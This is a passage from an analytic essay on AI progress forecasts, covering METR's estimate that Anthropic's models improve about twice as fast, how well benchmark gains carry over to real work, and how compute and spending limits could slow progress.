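Most of that gain also comes early. When AI is ten times as fast as people at its share of the work, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Making AI ten times faster again raises this only to 4.8. By then, further improvements in AI speed up research very little, so the feedback loop is much weaker. Still, a fivefold speed-up would shorten a ten-year wait for AGI to two years, and the limit would rise if people handed over more of the work, reaching twentyfold if only a twentieth stayed at human speed.

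Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way the loop could stall. Suppose a model's computing is split equally between two processes, and AI is good at improving only the first. AI can cut the total computing almost in half, but then progress stops until somebody improves the second process. Some parts of the software also have limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model. While a growth spurt lasts, it could look just like the start of lasting acceleration.

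### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether acceleration has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

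METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The result depends a good deal on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Other choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned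 to the tests than its competitors' models.

Public models show even less of a change. Epoch's index, which covers all developers, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. The last clear change of pace came in April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster. Coding agents did little research at the time, so AI's help probably didn't cause that speedup, and it may not be the only cause of the current one. Zvi Mowshowitz grants that anyone who looked only at released models could have argued that nothing had changed apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration shows up in the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

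METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training compute has historically grown about fourfold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so "effective compute", the product of the two, has grown about 12-fold a year. Capability scores have risen by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute has grown by a given factor. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would therefore have to grow by 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, software efficiency has to improve 28-fold a year instead of threefold, which is a larger change than a 1.9-fold speedup might seem to require.

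Anthropic's software may have improved that much, or part of the rise in the index may come from something narrower, such as more training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR says its estimate may be too high because the index focuses on such tasks, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But METR also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

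### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the jump that Mowshowitz mentions, supports the view that other causes mattered. According to a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company interviewed the people responsible for the model's advances and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI of the time.

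Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls in October, employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Still, the employees' figure is compatible with METR's. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they do their work as a whole about twice as fast.

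Estimates from surveys outside Anthropic are lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Value can rise less than speed if some of the work AI makes easier wasn't worth doing before.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated productivity from the amount of code written rather than from how productive people said they felt. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and equal usefulness is a large assumption, since an agent can easily write ten lines where a person would have written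 three.

Anthropic also keeps an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Even if Claude had done its 26% instantly, while people did everything else at their old speed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that this was mainly how AI was speeding up research.

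### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's full report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration can continue. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

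Anthropic said the omitted details could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks. That analysis could be useful if it shows how much faster research goes with the same resources. Another figure for the growth of the index would add less, because METR and Anthropic already roughly agree on that growth.

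METR says much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so more evidence might not have produced agreement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Anthropic's earlier public statements, if anything, understated AI's effect on its research speed, so outsiders have reason to doubt its reassurances as well as its boasts. In August it published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible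 that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that research can keep accelerating on its own. Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that research effort normally triples every year. If AI doubles that effort once and contributes nothing more, the pace of progress doubles immediately. But the easy ideas run out sooner, and a year later the pace is only 1.2 times the old one. To keep it doubled, effort would have to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold.

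Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They estimate how close the field is to such an acceleration by multiplying three quantities, whose product must be more than 1.

The first factor is the return to research, which is a/b in the equation above. When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The second factor is how much capability improves with better software. On Epoch's index, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The third is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains a point. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity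 by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. On that estimate, the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. They conclude that AI progress wasn't yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but that the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

Their threshold is quite sensitive to the yearly gain in software efficiency, which the studies they cite put anywhere from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may still be small. The last row below uses an invented figure for effort to show how much this could matter.

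| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 25% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough in the middle row, but the loop would have to become almost three times as strong in the last row.

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than that. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, and he credits the same economists' model for his chart of the loop's strength. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that they may need better AI just to keep that pace from slowing. He also thinks impressive AI numbers translate into much smaller gains in real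 research results. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Much of the gap between Naam and the economists could depend on which productivity reports one believes. In METR's May survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, a rise of 54% in a year. Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so the gain is about 3% a point, which is the lower end of Naam's range and a fifth of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. The survey didn't measure research at a leading laboratory, where people have better models and use them more, so 3% is probably too low for Anthropic. But 9% may be too high, since it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

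Naam published his essay in September, before METR's assessment, which seems to weaken his claim that acceleration wasn't visible, at least for Anthropic. The assessment does less to weaken his point about resources. Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing while METR's doubling took place, so the doubling can't show what would have happened without that growth.

Acceleration in AI research could also sustain itself without producing AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The acceleration needs only the narrow skills to sustain itself, so the broad ones might improve no faster than before.

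### Disputes about data and disputes about the exponents

The disputes over whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, and how much of that is due to AI, are mainly about data. So is most of the difference between 3% and 9% a point. Outsiders could settle a good part of this if laboratories published the sizes of their training runs and how much they spend on staff, experiments and running their own models.

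The dispute about a and b is harder to settle because we can estimate only their ratio from steady growth in the past. The ratio indicates whether doublings would get shorter under full automation, but not how quickly. It also comes from a time when people did the research. AI researchers might waste less effort because copies of a model could share every failed experiment, or they might waste more because thousands of copies might have the same idea. Mowshowitz and Naam could agree on every figure in METR's report and still disagree about 2028, because they expect different exponents once AI does most of the work.

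The need for experiments makes it harder for faster research to keep feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.8, so that doublings would get shorter if AI supplied all the research effort. If half of the effort instead depends on computing power for experiments, and that power stays fixed, R grows only as the square root of S, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. Better software would ease this limit by making some experiments need less computing power, but researchers can test some ideas only at full size.

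No public evidence shows how well AI researchers can make up for missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that tried to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but it was inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give teams random amounts of each, using AI in place of some of the human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper method they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same computing power, or with twice the computing power and the same researchers.

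Tracking a laboratory's pace for a year or so would settle most of the argument, provided its models improved while its staff and its computing power for experiments stayed the same. If software kept improving faster, better models would be speeding up the research that produces them. If the pace fell back, the acceleration of 2026 depended on resources that companies have to keep buying.

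## Whether gains on tests carry over to open-ended work

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast comes from tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes most human work. The interval will probably be short if models that get better at gradable tasks also get better at other work, but it could last much longer than you would expect from the scores if the gains are mostly limited to gradable tasks.

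### Why gradable tasks get ahead

People test AI on passing the bar exam instead of practising law, as Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* put it in late 2024. An exam question comes with everything needed to answer it, and the answer is right or wrong. Such questions also suit training, because a model that learns by trial and error needs quick, reliable grades on a great many attempts. Nobody can grade a choice of research direction that way, since it may take a year to find out whether it was good.

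The essay imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event until somebody notices that it has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate. One reader replied that several of the essay's examples of work AI can't do, such as sorting out an underperforming team, showed a lack of access more than a lack of intelligence. An AI that could read the team's emails might do the job well. The difference affects how long the interval could last, because a company can grant access in an afternoon, while a missing ability could take years to develop.

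### Timing people to measure machines

METR built its first time-horizon series from three sets of tasks. One set has 66 steps from software development that each take people between one and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours. METR put these different tests on one scale by timing people on every task, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

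| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the first five values, and the last comes from a newer set of tasks. When METR (2026) revised the series in January, it found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR thought the revised tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of any change between versions comes from the tasks.

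Horizons are much shorter if a model has to be reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the steepness of METR's success curve (β is about 0.58). Extrapolating the curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's data provide little evidence about such high success rates. Still, a model can clearly have a horizon of hours and fail fairly often at short tasks.

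*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own researchers on several ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few involve a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the series about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since GPT-4 did far worse than its successors on the same kind of artificial task. Models have improved at that kind of work, but how much they have improved at other work remains an open question.

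### Why the first suite ran out

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. If it solves nearly all the hardest tasks, a horizon of ten hours fits the results about as well as one of fifty. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted by Lee). The jump in the spring of 2026 could therefore have been partly noise. By the time Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, METR considered any higher value unreliable.

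Marcus correctly pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite was too easy only at a 50% success threshold, and that a threshold of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room to measure further progress. But the 80% horizon was also rising quickly, and had reached four hours with Mythos Preview.

METR published a replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks. The Information's article on it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reported that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold a year, and by the middle of 2028 a model could finish a task that takes a person a working year. The human times for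 the new tasks are partly estimates, though, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

### Games that nobody explains

François Chollet's ARC tests are meant to rule out one possible explanation for METR's results, that developers trained the models on similar software tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles, the best scores rose from about 3% in 2025 to 95%. ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, in March 2026. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

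OpenAI's better-known figure for Astra, 99.9%, comes from the harness with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize tests every model in its standard harness, so only the 62.7% can be compared with the earlier scores. OpenAI had already found that an older model, GPT-5.6, scored higher with two settings, one that kept its earlier reasoning and one that compressed old material to make room for new. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not a better model. The higher score may still be the better guide to what Astra can do with good software around it, because a person playing the games also remembers their recent thoughts.

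Models can evidently adapt to unfamiliar rules, but they may become good at unfamiliar games in general without becoming good at unfamiliar jobs. This is because a computer can grade a game automatically, so a developer can invent thousands of similar games for a model to practice on.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also show that a low score on a new test can be misleading. On 2 November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which tests models on long assignments in simulated workplaces. One puts the model in a private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. GDPx scores could also rise quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores did from 0.5%, so the low results don't show that office jobs are safe for decades. If they do rise that fast, it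 will again be hard to know whether models have learned office work or only this kind of simulation of it.

AI agents also still fail at many everyday tasks. In ShellBench, which tests personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, Astra did best, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks every time across three identical runs (UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*). A model that succeeded 79% of the time, with each run independent of the others, would get about that result. That success rate would be respectable on an exam but too low for an assistant who pays bills.

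### Work that only an expert can judge

For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, but he thought fully understanding the problem would take much more work.

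The Princeton experiment, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, supports the same conclusion. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, which would have been remarkable two years earlier, but the judges, who had written the two unpublished papers themselves, still rejected the results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both models are also older than Astra.

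Open-ended work can be hard for AI even if a computer can measure the result. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest where people had already found most of the easy improvements. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models were better value than people only on budgets of at most $3,300. They did poorly because they had too few good new ideas; vague goals can't explain the result, since the score was clear.

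Each of these results measures performance at one time, so it could reflect either a fixed delay between test scores and open-ended work or a widening gap. If METR had given its judgement tasks to GPT-4, GPT-5 and Astra, finding no difference would have been strong evidence that test gains don't carry over, while seeing the ideas improve from absurd to nearly useful would have been evidence that the gains do.

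### What agents manage inside OpenAI and Google

The companies' own records are better evidence of change, because they cover real work over several months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI reported in September that success rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine, and those may well be the most open-ended.

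OpenAI's November figures count work that agents finished on their own. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, but results still varied widely by type of work. Agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time but succeeded only 29% of the time when building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 29% figure fits METR's finding that models design poor tests.

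In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that METR's series badly overstates what AI can do. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He then estimated the task lengths that METR's tests would have predicted, using the rule that the length doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index. The predictions were 41 times his figure for Google and 33 times his figure for OpenAI.

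Part of that difference depends on whose working time is counted. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If the times in OpenAI's records are closer to a specialist's, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from index scores, not measured on the models that did the work.

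Researchers at OpenAI value the agents more than a 16-minute horizon would suggest. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). They also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. An agent can be very useful to someone who checks its work even when it is far from able to replace that person.

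### A fixed delay or a widening gap

A 33-fold gap between horizons on tests and in real work might not add much to the interval. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, real work is five doublings, or 18 months, behind. Even a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of two years. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, but he argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the tests.

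As a rough check, one can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates for March and October, treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as three hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as six.

| Horizon in OpenAI's work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

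Each side can find support in the same data. OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year, which by Naam's rule means a doubling every 3.7 months. Real work kept up fairly well with these gains at 50% success but fell far behind at 80%. Agents got much better at long tasks but for some reason kept failing at short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it was fitted to, although the 17-minute figure is close to Naam's own estimate.

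Bad requests could explain some of the persistent failures. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible as written, a model must complete all the others to reach 80% success at any length. If a tenth are impossible, it needs about 89% on the others. Naam corrected for this as well as he could, but a small error in the correction moves the 80% horizon a lot. The agents are still partly at fault, since a good colleague would notice that a request made no sense and ask about it.

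This makes a large difference to the length of the interval. Suppose the milestone is for AI to complete a month of real work, or 160 hours, with 80% success, and that in October 2026 it can complete 16 minutes of such work.

| Doubling time of the real 80% horizon | Time to reach a month's work |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 5 months | 3.8 years |
| 12 months | 9.2 years |
| 19 months | 14.6 years |

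If AGI arrived at that point, the interval would last between about seven and nineteen years, but all four rows assume that growth stays exponential. If the horizon instead kept adding four minutes every seven months, as it did between March and October, it would take about 1,400 years to reach a month's work. That forecast is absurd, but two measurements seven months apart aren't enough to distinguish linear growth from exponential growth.

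Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how hard it is to check the work. If a computer can check the answer, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. If only an expert can judge, the expert has to review all five attempts and may miss the one good answer. Mistakes can get through even in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the day after OpenAI released mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

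Many steps in AI research are easy to check, so the trend at 50% reliability may be enough to keep speeding up the work that leads to AGI, even while agents remain too unreliable to leave alone. AGI itself needs more, because a capable person can usually tell whether their own work is good. The widening gap at 80% reliability is therefore a better reason to doubt that AGI is close than to doubt that AI is accelerating research.

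### Data that would tell them apart

OpenAI's researchers may have learned over the year which tasks to hand over, but they may also have become more ambitious, which would make progress look slower than it was. A company could avoid both problems by setting aside a few hundred real requests, keeping them out of training, and giving them to every new model. Experts who didn't know which model or person had done the work could then grade it.

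It would also help to time some of the company's own researchers and METR's usual testers on the same sample of those tasks. That would show how much of Naam's 33-fold gap comes from comparing specialists with generalists. Sorting the failures by cause would show whether the agents lacked an ability, a necessary file or clear instructions.

Even without an experiment, another year of OpenAI's figures should be informative. If performance on real work lags behind test performance by a fixed delay, the 80% horizon will grow about tenfold by October 2027, from 16 minutes to more than two and a half hours. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be about 25 minutes.

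## What follows if computing power and money stop growing so fast

Forecasters extrapolate from doubling times measured during years when companies used far more computing power each year to train their best models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth came from higher spending, which can't keep rising at the same rate for long. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time spending growth slows, the rest of the interval could last much longer than recent progress suggests.

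### Why AGI may come either soon or much later

In 2025 Benjamin Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that AI would probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. He thinks more powerful AI is most likely to appear while companies are adding computing power and researchers fastest. Ege Erdil makes a similar point in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, and expects companies to be unable to sustain such fast growth beyond about 2030.

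Suppose the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve factors of ten. While training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 factors of ten. The chance that AGI arrives in any given year is then about 10%. If the growth of training compute slows to 1.4-fold a year, the yearly chance drops to 5%, or to 2% if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The range of twelve is invented, but with any other range the chance would still fall by about half, or by more if algorithmic progress also slowed.

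A lower chance of AGI each year can still add up, so "short or long" is an exaggeration. In the October 2026 update of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, his article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Todd gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, 30% that it comes later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, assuming no major pause. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

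Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated how long the slow period could last. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and he expected its data centre in Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing power. The cost of such a system was rising 2.35-fold a year, so it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He found the first figure borderline plausible, and the second plausible only if AI had become a huge commercial success. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take until 2050.

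Nesov didn't particularly expect this. It also requires that reasoning training fails to produce general new abilities and that nobody invents anything better. He took the first condition seriously because, in one experiment, models without reasoning training did better than models with it when both had many attempts at each problem. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that worry less convincing.

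### When money, chips, power and data could run short

The big cloud companies are investing about as much cash as they bring in. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at over $1 trillion for 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. This may be manageable for a while, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

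The leading laboratories are growing faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also found that the capacity companies add worldwide has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their computing power grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and they would need all the world's AI compute by about the end of 2027. Faster construction worldwide could prevent this, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says a large enough acceleration would take dramatic economic changes.

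Chips may run short before money does. TSMC has been able to expand its output of AI chips quickly by using capacity that had mostly gone to mobile phones, but 80,000 Hours estimates that AI now takes about half of its most advanced capacity. Once that share doubles, output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories and ASML supplies machines for them. Todd thinks this might limit the growth of world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Memory chips may also limit growth. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* thought AI was taking up TSMC's spare capacity only as fast as manufacturers could produce memory and packaging (the parts and assembly that turn a processor into a working AI chip).

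Electricity supply could become a serious problem between 2028 and 2030. Todd calculates that if AI chips keep selling at their present rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it, but they would still have to wait for new power plants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds about a year between starting it and using it, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035.

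Companies have also increased training compute by training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, the longest runs would reach that limit around 2027.

Good text could run out at about the same time as these other limits take effect. Nesov calculated that an efficiently designed model of 2028 or 2029 could need 1,400 trillion tokens, which might mean repeating 100 trillion good ones 14 times. Repeating text about five times does little harm, but further repetition teaches a model less and less. Epoch AI's older *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, much of it presumably poor, and estimated that images, video and audio might triple the usable data.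 Models can also produce training data by solving problems and keeping the solutions that a computer has verified. Todd thinks this largely solves the shortage, but it works best for mathematics and code, where AI is already strongest.

None of these limits would stop progress immediately. One of Nesov's readers expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because laboratories would still be learning to use the computers they had.

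### How much longer the same gains would take

If fivefold growth lasts four more years, until late 2030, training compute will rise by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. If it then grows 1.4-fold a year, from better chips alone, a second factor of 625 takes

ln 625 / ln 1.4 ≈ 19 years

Better algorithms shorten this considerably. If they multiply the value of each unit of computing power by *a* every year, before and after the slowdown, the time needed to repeat the four fast years is

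T = 4 × ln(5a) / ln(1.4a)

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute before the slowdown | Effective compute after it | Time to repeat the four fast years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | 19 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year | 7.5 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold a year | 14-fold a year | 5.9 years |
| 60-fold | 300-fold a year | 84-fold a year | 5.1 years |

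Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from about threefold to 60-fold, partly because researchers measure different things. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put it at about 3.5-fold. But the difference between threefold and 60-fold changes the estimated interval by little more than two years. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate regardless of compute growth, progress after 2030 will be at least half as fast as before, and the case for a long interval after 2030 is fairly weak.

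The 1.4-fold yearly growth rate is uncertain too. In the discussion of his post, Nesov accepted about 1.55 as roughly plausible, since spending would probably still rise a little. This would bring his second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to 2045. Another reader suggested that growth could instead be slower, because chip improvements depend on rising research spending and may stop if sales of AI chips stop growing. With growth of only 1.2-fold a year, the second factor of 625 would take 35 years without better algorithms and 8.5 years with a threefold yearly gain from them.

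### Whether better algorithms need more computing power

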